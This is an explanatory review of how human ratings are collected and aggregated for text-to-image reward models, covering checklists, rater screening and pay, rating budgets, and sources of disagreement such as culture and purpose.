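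To measure agreement, Zhang and colleagues had 16 other raters mark the test images again. They counted two boxes as matching if their overlap was at least half of their combined area. They reported an F1 score, which is 1 if every box has a match and 0 if none does. The score was 0.41 for mismatches and 0.28 for artifacts. Agreement may have been higher for mismatches because their boxes were about ten times as large, which makes a good overlap easier.

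In an experiment by Eldesokey and colleagues, six raters judged artifacts in two ways. Alpha was 0.39 when they scored each image from 1 to 5, and 0.82 when they painted over the faults with a brush. The researchers calculated the second figure from the share of the image that each rater had painted, so two raters who painted different hands of the same size would agree perfectly. The high figure is therefore compatible with the low ones for boxes. The brush seems to be a good way to find out how much of an image is faulty, but the boxes show that people often disagree about exactly where the faults are. A developer who wants to reward or penalise particular regions needs raters to agree on location.

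### One score and a list of elements

Raters don't have to locate a missing apple if they check the prompt's requirements instead of marking regions. In *EvalMuse-40K* (Han, Fan and colleagues, 2024), raters gave each image an overall alignment score from 1 to 5 and also said whether it showed each element of the prompt. The dataset has 40,000 images, made by 20 generators from 4,000 prompts. Half of the prompts came from real users, and the other half tested specific skills such as counting.

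GPT-4, a language model, split each prompt into elements and wrote a yes/no question for each. One example in its instructions is a prompt for several face masks and "0 nun". The question is whether there are any nuns in the photo, and the correct answer is listed as "no". This avoids the problem that Gecko's checklist had with the church without a steeple, as long as the scoring counts "no" as correct for such questions. Raters could also flag a prompt that GPT-4 had split wrongly or that made no sense, so they didn't have to answer bad questions.

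The rating had three stages:

1. Raters practised on a small set of images. Reviewers checked their work, and the team clarified the instructions where people had gone wrong.
2. Three raters judged each image, with a fourth person checking quality.
3. If the highest and lowest of the three overall scores were at least 2 points apart, more raters judged the image, for up to six in total. The final label was the average.

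Han and colleagues report that about 75% of the images had a gap of less than 2 points. If each of the others received three more ratings, the third stage added about 25% to the rating work, whereas giving every image six ratings would have doubled it. Spending the extra money on the doubtful cases is sensible, but the rule can only find errors that raters don't share. If all three raters overlook the missing apple and give the picture a 5, it gets no further ratings. And if raters disagree because they read the prompt differently, three more ratings make the average steadier, but it still combines two readings and may be a score that hardly any rater would choose.

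In the element checks, raters said that the images showed the requested colour 64% of the time on average, but the requested number only 28% of the time, the lowest of any category. A developer with only the overall scores out of five would know that many images were mediocre, but not that counting was the main weakness.

Han and colleagues trained a scoring model on both kinds of answer. It predicts the overall score and a score for each element in one pass. Its overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the raters' scores on new prompts, compared with 0.47 for ImageReward. Most of this gap probably comes from the training data, since several other models reached about 0.77 after fine-tuning on the same dataset.

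Averaging the predicted element scores worked less well, with a correlation of 0.69. This suggests that overall judgements depend on more than the share of elements an image gets right. People may care more about some elements than others, and the list of elements may be incomplete. The published comparisons don't include the same model trained without the element answers, so they don't show whether those answers made the overall score more accurate.

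### Criteria written for each prompt

A list made from the prompt can miss qualities that matter for a particular image, such as whether a poster's text is readable or what expression a character has in a story illustration. In *DyCoRM*, Qian, Jia and colleagues (2026) had raters write the criteria themselves. The first rater looked at a prompt and two images and proposed five criteria. Other raters then took turns adding, removing or rewording criteria until three in a row made no changes. Raters next compared the two images on each criterion and overall, with ties allowed, and the team kept an answer only if more than 70% of the raters agreed on it.

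The result was 23,378 image pairs with about four criteria each. At least four people had to settle the criteria for each pair before anyone compared the images. Qian and colleagues call this "substantially more expensive" than asking only for overall preferences.

The criteria capture reasons that an overall choice would hide. In a test set of 822 pairs, the better image depended on the criterion in 35% of cases. The share among ordinary pairs is probably lower, because the team deliberately looked for such pairs. The reward model trained on this data predicted the raters' choice on a single criterion 70% of the time, compared with 51% for HPSv3, a reward model trained on overall preferences. This comparison is a little unfair to HPSv3, which can't take a criterion as a separate input, so the researchers added the criterion to the end of the prompt.

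For overall preferences, the benefit is much less clear. The full model was right on 79.1% of the test pairs, compared with 78.5% without the training stage in which it learned to write criteria and 78.1% without training on several criteria at once. The larger drop is about eight pairs. On four older datasets that record only overall preferences, the model's accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of HPSv3's. Criteria seem worth collecting if someone will later use the reward model to judge images on a specific criterion, but there is little sign that they help much if it only has to pick the image people like better.

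Raters also don't always write criteria about alignment. One published example has a long prompt about a market stall with mangos, papayas and pomegranates. Its four criteria cover texture, the naturalness of the people, composition, and light and colour, but none is about whether all three fruits are present. With criteria like these, the two-apple picture from the earlier example might win on every criterion. The first rater's list may also influence reviewers, since approving a reasonable list is easier than noticing what is missing.

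### Combining the answers

Most ways of fine-tuning a generator need a single number, so someone has to decide how much each answer counts. *VisionReward* (2024) learns this from people's choices. A model answers a long list of yes/no questions about an image, and each answer becomes a number x. The reward is a weighted sum,

r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and logistic regression on side-by-side comparisons finds the weights that best predict which image people preferred. This amounts to the Bradley-Terry model with a checklist inside it.

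Suppose the only two questions are whether the number is right and whether the light is attractive, and "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. If the weights are 1 for the number and 1.5 for the light, the two-apple picture scores 1.5 and the plain one scores 1. The model then predicts that people will prefer the two-apple picture 62% of the time. A developer who wants a reward for alignment can see that the question about light caused this and drop it, after which the plain picture wins. A reward model trained only on the overall choices has no separate weight for light to remove.

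A weighted sum still allows an image to make up for a missing apple with good qualities elsewhere.

### When overall ratings made a better reward

The most direct test of whether detailed feedback helps a reward model had discouraging results. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) used about 5,000 images made by DALL-E and Stable Diffusion from more than 1,300 prompts. Nine people had rated each image from 1 to 4 for how satisfied they would be with it as a phone background, on a T-shirt or in a presentation slide. The researchers averaged the nine ratings and divided the images into good and bad.

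They then trained two kinds of reward model. The coarse model predicted good or bad directly from the image and prompt. The fine-grained model first used a network to predict up to twelve attributes, then combined them in a weighted sum to predict good or bad. Eight attributes concerned the image, such as whether it was distorted, photorealistic, bright or funny. The other four concerned its alignment with the prompt's objects, descriptions, actions and relations. Both kinds of model learned the final good-or-bad prediction from the same human ratings.

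The coarse model predicted the ratings of new images better than the fine-grained model when both had the same number of training images. Its advantage was larger when both had the same budget, assuming every attribute costs the same to collect. Adding the alignment attributes to the image attributes improved the fine-grained model, but the coarse model still performed better.

All twelve attributes, however, came from automatic methods rather than people. PaLI, a model that answers questions about images, judged the eight image attributes, and VQ², an automatic question-and-answer method, judged the four for alignment. If VQ² produced no question of a certain type for a prompt, the image counted as correct on that attribute. The experiment thus compares overall ratings from people with details from machines, some of which were probably wrong. Collins and colleagues list this as one possible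 explanation, along with averaging ratings that people gave for different uses, a reward model that was too simple, and the possibility that detail doesn't help with this task.

The two-stage design is also a handicap in itself. The second stage receives only the twelve attributes as input, so it can't account for anything else that makes people like an image. The coarse model has no such restriction. The scoring model in *EvalMuse-40K* avoids the problem by learning the overall score and the elements together, so a negative result for the two-stage design doesn't carry over to it.

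The coarse model's advantage also disappeared in a test with people. The researchers chose 194 pairs of newly generated images on which the two reward models strongly disagreed, and three people compared each pair. They preferred the image the coarse model scored higher in 25.6% of votes and the one the fine-grained model scored higher in 24.9%, and were unsure in the other 49.5%. People were often even less sure about single attributes, and could not say which image was more chaotic 74% of the time or which was funnier 99% of the time.

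In a second experiment, Collins and colleagues defined the verdict themselves, so they knew exactly which attributes mattered. A fixed set of rules labelled an image good or bad according to whether PaLI judged it photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. This time, a fine-grained model trained on those three attributes beat the coarse one. Adding the remaining image attributes made little difference, but training on them without those three made the model much worse.

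This case is artificial and gives no evidence about what people like in a picture, but it shows that the benefit of detailed questions depends on asking about the right things. Nobody knows all the attributes that determine general satisfaction, whereas the prompt contains most of those that matter for alignment. If the prompt is "three red apples on a blue plate", a developer doesn't have to guess which attributes to ask about. Alignment is therefore a much better candidate for detailed questions than overall preference, although the experiment with human-made details that would confirm this is still missing.

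### What the extra questions cost

Collins and colleagues also timed the people who compared the pairs. An overall preference took 52.7 seconds on average. Distortion took 56.1 seconds, but the other seven attributes took only 13 to 24 seconds each. All eight together took 186 seconds, or about 3.5 times as long as the overall question, so the assumption that each question takes equally long overstated the time needed for detailed feedback. Correcting it doesn't change the result of the first experiment, where the fine-grained model lost even with the same number of images.

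In the time one rater needs to answer those eight questions about a pair, raters could give an overall answer on three or four pairs. For a developer choosing between the two formats, the detailed answers therefore have to be more useful than overall answers on more images, or more opinions on the same images. Drawing boxes takes longer than answering a short question. Zhang and colleagues' raters spent about 1,085 hours on their 30,000 images, or 130 seconds per image.

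Several teams have reduced raters' work by having a program write the first draft. For *ImagenWorld* (2026), a model listed possible faults, and 22 expert raters ticked the real ones and added missing ones by hand, taking 30 to 90 seconds per image. In *Mismatch Quest*, Gordon, Bitton and colleagues (2023) had programs explain each mismatch and draw a box around it, then asked three raters whether each part was correct. All three raters approved only 66% of the cases, and the researchers discarded the rest. The drafts therefore needed checking, but raters who only approve or tick may overlook a fault that the program didn't suggest. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) mostly removes people and shifts the work to scoring, which takes 20 model calls per image.

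Detailed questions prevent some rating errors but add others. A rater who has to answer "Are there three apples?" is less likely to forget to count, and less likely to be influenced by pretty light, than one who scores the whole picture. A mistake also does less damage, because it affects only one of the six answers on the apple checklist. This holds only if the developer combines the answers sensibly. Suppose a rater gets 2% of the questions wrong. If an image needs six "yes" answers to count as a match, a perfect image will fail about 11% of the time. Taking a majority vote of three raters on each question reduces that to less than 1%.

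The new errors mostly come from gaps in the list, which all the raters share. Long lists may also tire people. Collins and colleagues cite research suggesting that questions about many attributes can overload raters and lead to more mistakes.

Finer questions are most likely to be worth asking when the prompt makes several checkable requests, the developer will use the separate answers, and someone has checked the list. They are also worth asking to find out what a generator gets wrong or to repair part of an image, since overall ratings can't be used for either. If the aim is only to predict which picture people will like, the evidence favours collecting more overall ratings.

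Yarom and colleagues asked for details only after a "no", which saves time on images that are fine. This saves the most when the generator is good, but it has the same weakness as the third stage of *EvalMuse-40K*. If raters don't notice the missing apple and answer "yes", they are never asked about the number. A developer can guard against this by having raters complete the full checklist for a random sample of the images that passed.

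## Recruiting raters and deciding how many ratings to collect

Even a good checklist works only if raters read it and look at the image. Developers get most of their ratings from four groups: crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online; company staff trained for the job; experts, such as artists; and people who vote on images while using a generator for their own purposes.

| Raters | Cost | Attention | Whose wishes the answers reflect |
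|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | A few cents per answer | Varies widely, so they need screening | Those of whoever takes the task |
| Trained staff | Higher, with long preparation | Usually good, since supervisors can check the work | Mostly those of the people who wrote the rules |
| Experts | Highest, and few are available | Usually good | The experts', which may differ from the public's |
| Users | Almost nothing per vote | Varies, and often nobody checks it | The users' own, for any quality they care about |

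Experts are rarely worth their cost for rating alignment, because most checks, such as counting apples, take no expertise. They help with prompts that require special knowledge, such as a particular building or painting style, but Eldesokey and colleagues' results suggest that reference images can often substitute for that knowledge at lower cost. Users have an advantage over any hired rater because they know what they meant by the prompt. For example, a crowdworker has to guess whether "a peaceful kitchen" should have people in it.

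### Screening crowdworkers

Otani and colleagues tested several screening rules on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a large crowdwork website. They used the same set-up as in their wording experiment, with three ratings for each image. They offered the task on the same day to four groups of adults, and each group had to meet different requirements.

| Requirement | Alpha for alignment | Median seconds per task | Alignment score, generated images | Alignment score, real photographs |
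|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5,000 past tasks, at least 99% approved | 0.10 | 12 | 4.63 | 4.94 |
| The same, plus living in an English-speaking country | 0.26 | 16 | 4.18 | 4.76 |
| The same two, plus a three-question test | 0.40 | 20 | 4.23 | 4.67 |
| Amazon's "Master" status | 0.44 | 25 | 4.18 | 4.81 |

A long record of approved work was a poor filter. Raters who had to meet only that requirement worked fastest and agreed with each other least, and Otani and colleagues suspect that these raters weren't paying attention. They also scored generated images higher than any other group did. The difference was larger for fidelity, where their average score was 3.81 out of 5, compared with 2.65 from the Masters.

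These errors look systematic rather than random. This group's scores were close to 5, whereas clicking at random on a five-point scale would pull the average towards 3. If hurried raters tend to click near the top of the scale, they share a bias, and collecting more ratings from them would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong score. A reward model trained on their answers would learn to score nearly every image as a good match for its prompt.

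The test was small, so the difference between 0.40 and 0.44 means little. The three-question test also shrank the pool of raters so much that the work took longer to finish, so Otani and colleagues chose the Masters for their main study. But Master status exists only on Amazon's website, and the criteria for it are unclear. Raters can easily get around the location rule with a VPN, which hides where they are connecting from.

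Paying by the task probably made things worse, because careful raters earned less per hour. Each task in this pilot paid $0.04, so at the median speeds in the table, the fastest group earned about $12 an hour and the careful Masters earned less than $6. For the main study, Otani and colleagues raised the pay to $0.05 per task, or about $10 an hour at the median speed of 18 seconds. They collected 15,000 answers on captions of ordinary photographs in 30 hours, for about $750 before Amazon's fees.

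Recent projects report similar or lower hourly pay. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) paid raters about $10 an hour to compare images, gave them a checklist for alignment and told them to ignore style. *MONET* (2026) paid raters in the Philippines $6 an hour to judge which of two captions better described an image. It estimates the average wage there at about $1.50 an hour. None of these projects tested different rates of pay, so they don't show how much a higher wage would improve accuracy.

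In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) criticise Otani and colleagues' protocol for having no attention checks, which are questions with obvious answers that test whether a rater is still looking. For alignment, a check might show a picture of a bicycle with the apple prompt. The criticism seems fair, because Master status reflects past work and can't show whether a rater is still reading the prompts after 200 pictures.

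Fazlija and colleagues also object to the protocol's public entry requirements, because people can lie to meet them. For their own studies of whether images look altered, they recruited through Prolific, a website that can filter participants without telling them the criteria. They recommend a base rate of around £9 an hour. Participants first take a colour-vision test and a comprehension test, and those who fail the colour test still get paid for their time. A colour test would also be useful for rating alignment, since some colour-blind raters can't reliably tell whether the apples are red.

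### ImageReward: trained staff and written rules

Xu and colleagues hired raters for ImageReward through a data-labelling company. Candidates studied a written guide and took a test. The researchers rejected those whose answers agreed too little with the researchers' own answers and with the raters' combined answers. About 96% of those hired had at least a college-level education.

For each prompt, a rater worked through three steps:

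1. Choose a category for the prompt and flag any problems, such as unclear wording.
2. Score each image from 1 to 7 for alignment, fidelity and overall quality, and tick any faults.
3. Sort the four to nine images into five slots from best to worst, with at most two images in a slot.

The software refused any ranking that contradicted the rater's own scores. Inspectors then checked every answer and sent invalid ones to another rater.

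The guide also explained how to compare images when one was better in some ways and worse in others. In most cases, raters were to give fidelity and harmlessness more weight than alignment. The main exception was an image that clearly matched the prompt better and was only slightly worse in other ways. If the prompt asks for three apples, an image with three should therefore beat one with two if its only fault is an odd-looking stem, but it could lose if the apples are badly deformed.

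Rules like these should make raters more consistent, but they do so by replacing the raters' priorities with the researchers'. A reward model trained on the rankings learns the researchers' priorities. Someone who wants a reward for alignment alone would do better to train on the separate alignment scores.

Two months of work produced 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts, or about 15 pairs per prompt. The number of independent opinions is much smaller, because a single rater ranked all the images for each prompt. If that rater misread the prompt, many of its pairs could be wrong at once. Raters could easily misread prompts because they worked with machine translations into Chinese, and a bad translation could also mislead the inspector. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that having several people rate each prompt might have made the data more consistent.

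### HPDv3: an entry test and many raters per pair

In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) asked many more people about each pair of images. HPDv3, the dataset for their reward model, has 1.17 million comparisons. Twenty professional artists first judged 600 pairs. To become a rater, a person had to match the artists' answers on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn at random from those 600.

Someone who guessed would pass the test only 0.6% of the time, but someone who agrees with the artists' answers 80% of the time would still fail on 37% of attempts. The artists agreed with each other only 80% of the time, so some of the people who failed may have had different taste. About 89% of the raters were between 18 and 40, and they included students, teachers, engineers and freelancers as well as artists.

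Between 9 and 19 raters then judged each pair. The paper gives a 90% threshold for agreement among the raters of a pair, and a separate minimum "confidence score" of 95% for including a pair in the training set.

The confidence score must depend on more than the share of raters who chose the winner, perhaps on the ability scores that the published examples list for some raters. In one example, 8 of 9 raters (89%) agreed and the score was 0.98, while in another, about 95% of 19 raters agreed and the score was only 0.95. The 90% threshold can't have applied strictly to every pair, because average agreement in the dataset was 76.5%. The confidence score is therefore the better guide to which pairs the reward model learned from.

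Keeping only the high-confidence pairs removes many random mistakes, but also genuine disagreement. If raters split six to three between the pretty picture with two apples and the plain one with three, the filter would probably remove the pair. If nearly all raters choose the pretty picture, the pair stays in the training data, and the reward model learns to give a higher score to the image with the wrong number of apples.

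This is quite likely to happen, because the raters' task was to choose the image they preferred, considering detail, artistry and aesthetics among other things. The guideline included the instruction "do not only consider the text and image correlation". Some raters also answered very quickly. In the two published examples, the fastest answers took 0.9 and 1.3 seconds, hardly enough time to read a prompt and look at two images. An entry test can't prevent this, since people may take more care over the test than over the work that follows.

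Ma and colleagues point out that agreement between raters was higher in HPDv3 than in HPDv2, an earlier dataset, where it averaged 59.9%. Better raters may be part of the reason, but HPDv3 also compares images from early generators with carefully selected photographs, and many of those pairs must be easy to judge.

This process produced about 652,000 of the training pairs, so even at nine votes each, raters must have cast at least 5.9 million votes.

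### Pick-a-Pic: users' own choices

For Pick-a-Pic, Yuval Kirstain and colleagues built a web application that generates two images from any prompt the user types. The user clicks on the better image or declares a tie, and a new image replaces the rejected one. Ma and colleagues count about 584,000 pairs in the dataset, more than four times as many as in ImageReward. HPDv3 includes similar choices from users of Midjourney, a commercial generator that offers four images for each prompt. Arena's votes, which Ban and colleagues used, also come from users.

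Users' choices are cheap to collect and come from people who want the images, but users aren't asked to judge alignment. A user who asked for three apples may pick a picture with two, and that choice is misleading data for a developer training a reward for counting. Xu and colleagues describe data from online clicking as noisy and lacking consistent standards. Users' choices are also hard to check because usually only one person votes on each pair, so agreement between raters can't be measured.

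Ma and colleagues tested how much the source of the ratings matters by training the same kind of reward model separately on three datasets and measuring how often it predicted the recorded choices in each dataset's test set.

| Training data | Accuracy on ImageReward | Accuracy on Pick-a-Pic | Accuracy on HPDv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward (trained staff) | 65.5% | 64.4% | 80.5% |
| Pick-a-Pic (users) | 61.0% | 70.6% | 80.2% |
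| HPDv2 (hired raters) | 62.6% | 64.4% | 82.3% |

Each reward model did best on choices from its own source. The one trained on users' choices was 6 percentage points better than the others at predicting users' choices, but 4.5 points worse than ImageReward at predicting trained staff's choices. Some of this is probably due to the prompts and images, which also differ between the datasets. Still, the results are a good reason to choose raters who resemble the generator's intended users, or who follow rules that the developer wants the reward model to learn.

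### How one laboratory collects alignment scores

*Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba's Z-Image team, which develops image generators, collects its ratings. Raters score alignment, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility separately, from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. Their guide describes which kinds of error should lead to each whole-number score. For example, an image should get a 4 for one or two subtle defects and a 3 for more obvious errors in the main subject. The two-apple picture would presumably get a 3 for alignment.

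Each score level also comes with 15 to 20 example images, so a rater can look for the most similar example instead of interpreting a phrase like "minor error". The team adds difficult cases to the guide as raters find them. Both steps should help raters use the scale in the same way.

Raters first score each image against the guide. They then compare images that have the same prompt and roughly the same score, and raise or lower the scores by half a point if they see a difference. This comparison should recover some of the small differences that a scale alone misses. Reviewers check the results, and the team uses data only from raters whose accuracy in these checks is above a set threshold.

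Most training images get only one score. For each test image, the team collects several scores, drops the highest and lowest, and combines the rest. This is a sensible way to divide a budget because scoring errors can average out over many training images, while errors in the test set distort every later comparison.

The method also gives raters information that the reward model doesn't receive. The example images alone would take about 307,000 tokens (the units of a model's input), too many to include each time the model scores an image. Raters can also compare several images, while the model receives only one at a time. The model therefore has to learn the raters' standard from their scores.

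The team's larger reward model predicts human preferences on its own test set with 89.6% accuracy. But the team also wrote the guide its raters follow, so if the guide were too lenient about missing objects, the training and test scores could contain the same error.

### How many prompts, ratings and people

Few researchers explain how they chose the number of ratings. Of the 20 papers with human evaluation in Otani and colleagues' survey, 18 gave the number of images, 11 gave the number of raters, and only four gave the number of ratings per image. Three stated what raters were paid, and two stated the rules for screening them.

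Suppose a generator makes one image for each of N prompts, each image gets K ratings, and R different people share the work equally. The uncertainty in the generator's average score is then roughly

variance ≈ V_images / N + V_slips / (N × K) + V_strictness / R

V_images measures how much the generator's images differ in quality, V_slips measures how much one person's answers vary at random, and V_strictness measures how much some people score higher than others overall. Asking more people about each image reduces the effect of slips, but not the error from an unlucky choice of prompts. Strictness matters less if the same people rate every generator, because most of it then cancels out. The formula has no term for biases that all raters share, because changing N, K or R doesn't reduce them.

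Otani and colleagues had ratings of four image generators on 1,000 captions. To measure the effect of using fewer captions, they repeatedly drew smaller random sets and checked how much the average scores changed. With small sets, the ranking could easily change by chance. They conclude in one place that a stable ranking takes more than 100 captions, and in another that it takes more than 500.

Both numbers are reasonable, because the number of prompts needed depends on how close the generators are. LAFITE and CogView2, the closest two on alignment, differed by 0.18 standard deviations. If the images vary independently, 100 prompts would rank these two correctly about 90% of the time, and 500 prompts more than 99% of the time. Stable Diffusion led LAFITE by 0.72 standard deviations, so about ten prompts would rank those two correctly 95% of the time. Halving the difference between two generators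 quadruples the number of prompts needed for the same accuracy.

To study how many ratings each image needs, the researchers collected 60 ratings each for 13 real photographs and 13 images that Stable Diffusion made from the same captions. When they drew only a few of the 60 ratings at random, the generated images sometimes appeared to match the captions better than the photographs did. The problem is probably smaller for ordinary images, because the study deliberately used images on which raters had disagreed in a pilot. As a cautious rule, the researchers suggest relying only on differences of more than half a point on the five-point scale.

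With a budget of 3,000 ratings, a developer could get one rating for each of 3,000 images or three for each of 1,000. According to the formula, the first option is better. N × K is 3,000 either way, so the effect of slips is the same, but having more prompts reduces the effect of differences between images.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reaches a different conclusion for tests of whether one AI model is better than another. In simulations based on seven datasets, it finds that collecting as many as 100 responses per item on fewer items can give more reproducible results for the same budget. These tests account for how responses to each item vary, whereas the formula covers only the overall average. Several ratings per image are also needed to find out which generator does better on a particular prompt, or how raters' opinions of an image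 are divided.

The number of ratings needed can rise further when the simulation also follows each rater's habits across items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that, by one measure, the best number of raters per item then increased from 40 to 100 on DICES, a dataset of chatbot safety ratings. On a dataset about toxic language, it increased from 9 to 20 when separate groups of raters handled separate batches. Neither dataset is about images, so these numbers may not apply to image ratings. But the reason for the increase still applies, because a strict rater who judges 200 pictures affects all 200 scores. Otani and colleagues limited each person to 250 tasks, a simple way to reduce this effect.

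For training a reward model, it usually makes sense to start with one careful rating on each of many images or pairs. Some still need a second and third rating to measure how often raters disagree. A random sample of a few hundred is enough for this, and it can also show whether more ratings across the whole dataset would be worth paying for.

### Machine judges that decide how many people look

Some images need more ratings than others, and a program can help to find them. Sheng, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *CropReward*, used this method to collect preferences between different crops of the same photograph. Five AI models first judged each pair independently, choosing one crop, the other, or a tie. Their votes determined how many people would see the pair:

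- If all five models agreed, two people judged it.
- If four agreed, or three agreed and the other two gave different answers, four people judged it.
- If the vote was closer than that, six people judged it.

If the raters disagreed, one more person reviewed the pair, and the majority decided. Raters never saw the models' votes, so those votes couldn't directly influence their answers. Twenty graduate students who specialised in image aesthetics and composition judged all 106,995 pairs this way.

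The savings depend on how often the models agree. If they were unanimous on 60% of pairs and badly split on 15%, the average pair would need 3.1 people before any extra reviews, instead of six. *EvalMuse-40K* also concentrated extra ratings on doubtful images, but it identified them by disagreement among the first three people. Using models to identify them lets easy pairs start with two people instead of three.

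The weakness is that all five models can agree and be wrong. The students were judging the composition of photographs, and the method could work less well for alignment, especially for counting. Suppose all five models overlook the missing apple, and each person who looks at the pair has an independent 30% chance of overlooking it too. Because the models agree, the pair gets only two people, with a third to break ties, and the final label is wrong 22% of the time. With six people and a seventh to break ties, it would be wrong 13% of the time.

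Ma and colleagues trained a model on a hand-picked part of HPDv3 and used it to select older comparisons from HPDv2 for their training set. A filter like this can remove mistakes, but it may also remove the choices of people with unusual taste, and nobody rechecks the comparisons it rejects.

Developers can check for such problems at modest cost by sending a random sample of the unanimous pairs to six people anyway. If the six raters often reach a different label than two would have, the models' agreement is unreliable for that kind of prompt, and developers should stop using it to justify collecting fewer ratings.

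## Why raters disagree and how their answers become labels

Three raters might split two to one over an image because one of them made a mistake or because they read the prompt differently. The developer should correct mistakes but not differences in interpretation, so it helps to know what usually makes raters disagree.

### Slips and unclear instructions

Some recorded answers seem to be mistakes. *When Preferences Diverge* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2025) gives an example from Pick-a-Pic, the collection of users' own choices. For the prompt "Dramatic image of the titanic sinking into a glass of water", the recorded choice was the image that looked worse and matched the prompt less well. The user may have clicked on the wrong picture or misunderstood the task.

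Attentive raters also give different answers when the question is vague. Eldesokey and colleagues asked raters to score visual faults from 1 to 5 in images generated from prompts that often cause such faults. On 62.2% of the images, the gap between the highest and lowest score exceeded the researchers' threshold for extreme disagreement. A single score has to cover both how many faults there are and how much they matter, and raters can weigh these differently.

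Clear instructions should remove some of this disagreement. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) had raters compare images that matched a prompt with images that looked more typical but got something wrong. Raters were told to judge only the match in meaning, and not to prefer an image for being common, realistic or attractive unless the prompt asked for that. Most pairs of raters reached moderate to substantial agreement. The study had no group with vaguer instructions, so it doesn't show how much the wording helped, but Otani and colleagues' pilot suggests that clear wording can help a lot.

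No rating guide covers every case. In their guide for ImageReward, Xu and colleagues explain how to weigh alignment against other qualities, but for borderline cases they ask which image the rater would prefer to receive from an AI painter, which leaves the decision to the rater's own taste.

Rating rules that try to cover every case can make raters agree on worse labels. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) repeats a cautionary tale about UCLA researchers who wanted high agreement when classifying violence on television. They got it, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos*, a show of amateur clips, in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would accept. A rule that a partly hidden apple never counts would also make raters agree, even if most users would count it.

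### Hard prompts and close calls

Some prompts are difficult to judge under any instructions. Wiles and colleagues give the example "A bottle of Irn-Bru is sitting on a shelf". Irn-Bru is a Scottish soft drink, and a rater who has never seen it can't tell whether the bottle is right, so they may label the image incorrectly. A reference photo would solve this. It wouldn't help with another of their examples, "a futuristic sculpture", where raters genuinely disagree because they have different ideas of what looks futuristic.

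Raters also disagree more about long prompts. Wiles and colleagues compared prompts on which raters agreed closely, for every image generator and rating format, with prompts on which they consistently differed. Among prompts from existing collections, the average length was 54 characters where raters agreed and 173 where they didn't. Among prompts written to test specific skills, the averages were 21 and 82. Raters agreed about "a green boat" and "two mushrooms", but not about a prompt that described where some soup was relative to a cheese platter, wine glasses and crackers. A long prompt gives raters more details to miss and more chances to disagree about which details matter.

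Raters also often disagree because the two images are nearly equal. Zhang and colleagues showed 25 people a second pair from Pick-a-Pic, made for the prompt "A human girl who used to be a cat, fantasy illustration", and asked which they preferred, considering both looks and alignment. Eighteen chose one image and seven chose the other. The user who made the original choice had picked the same image as the seven.

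Two images can look different and still be about equally good overall. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes work with three organisations of disabled people on how generated images portray their communities. In early trials, the organisations' representatives struggled to choose between images that were bad for different reasons, such as one that infantilised a disabled person and one that left out the disability. The researchers switched to scoring each image on its own. The same problem arises with two red apples on a blue plate and three red apples on a green one. Raters may see what is wrong with each picture and still disagree about which matches the prompt better.

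### Different purposes

People also judge an image differently depending on what they want it for. *Understanding Subjectivity through the Lens of Motivational Context in Model-Generated Image Satisfaction* (Dutta, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with nine raters and 1,338 prompts, each with four generated images. The raters scored from 1 to 4 how well each image would work as a phone background, an illustration in a presentation or a T-shirt graphic. Three raters scored each prompt's images for each purpose.

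The table gives alpha. The researchers compared each rater's scores with the other raters' average for the same purpose, and also compared the average scores for different purposes.

| Purpose | Within this purpose | With phone background | With presentation | With T-shirt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone background | 0.35 | – | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Presentation | 0.44 | 0.30 | – | 0.46 |
| T-shirt | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.46 | – |

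An average is steadier than one person's scores, so if the purpose made no difference, agreement between purposes should be somewhat higher than agreement within them. For presentations and T-shirts it is very slightly higher, so similar images seem to suit both. For phone backgrounds it is lower, which suggests that people want something different on their phones. One picture of a hedgehog averaged 3.3 for a T-shirt but only 2 for a phone.

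The evidence is fairly weak, though. A different group of only three people judged the same prompt for each purpose, so some of the gap may come from differences between the people in each group.

When the task doesn't state a purpose, each rater has to imagine one. Averaging ratings across purposes doesn't solve this, because it combines answers to different questions. Collins and colleagues did this when they averaged ratings for the same three uses before training their reward models. Purpose probably affects alignment ratings less than satisfaction ratings, since a picture has the same number of apples on a T-shirt as on a slide. But it can still change how strict a rater is about a missing apple.

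### Culture and demographic groups

Whether an image matches its prompt can depend on where the rater grew up. In *CulturalFrames*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) wrote 983 prompts about family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and important dates in ten countries, and three people from the relevant country judged each image. Given a prompt about a couple exchanging vows at a Hindu wedding, a generator may show the couple but leave out the sacred fire or the priest. Someone who knows such weddings may expect both, even though the prompt mentions neither. A rater from elsewhere could reasonably call the picture a perfect match.

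The images fell short of raters' expectations 44% of the time. In 68% of these cases the image lacked something the prompt stated, in 49% it lacked something the prompt only implied, and in some it lacked both. Raters' agreement on alignment was low (alpha = 0.32). Differences between countries can't explain this, because all three raters of an image came from the same country.

The largest study of demographic groups concerns harm instead of alignment. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) describes DIVE, a dataset of 1,000 prompts and images with about 32,000 responses. The team recruited raters from 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities, and kept the 637 who passed attention checks. Each rater judged how harmful roughly 50 images were and how harmful other people would find them. Overall agreement was 0.24.

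The average differences between groups were small. A randomly chosen woman's rating was higher than a randomly chosen man's with probability 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference. The figure was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, and 0.503 for people aged 18 to 27 compared with those aged 44 or over. The gaps narrowed when the question was about harm to others.

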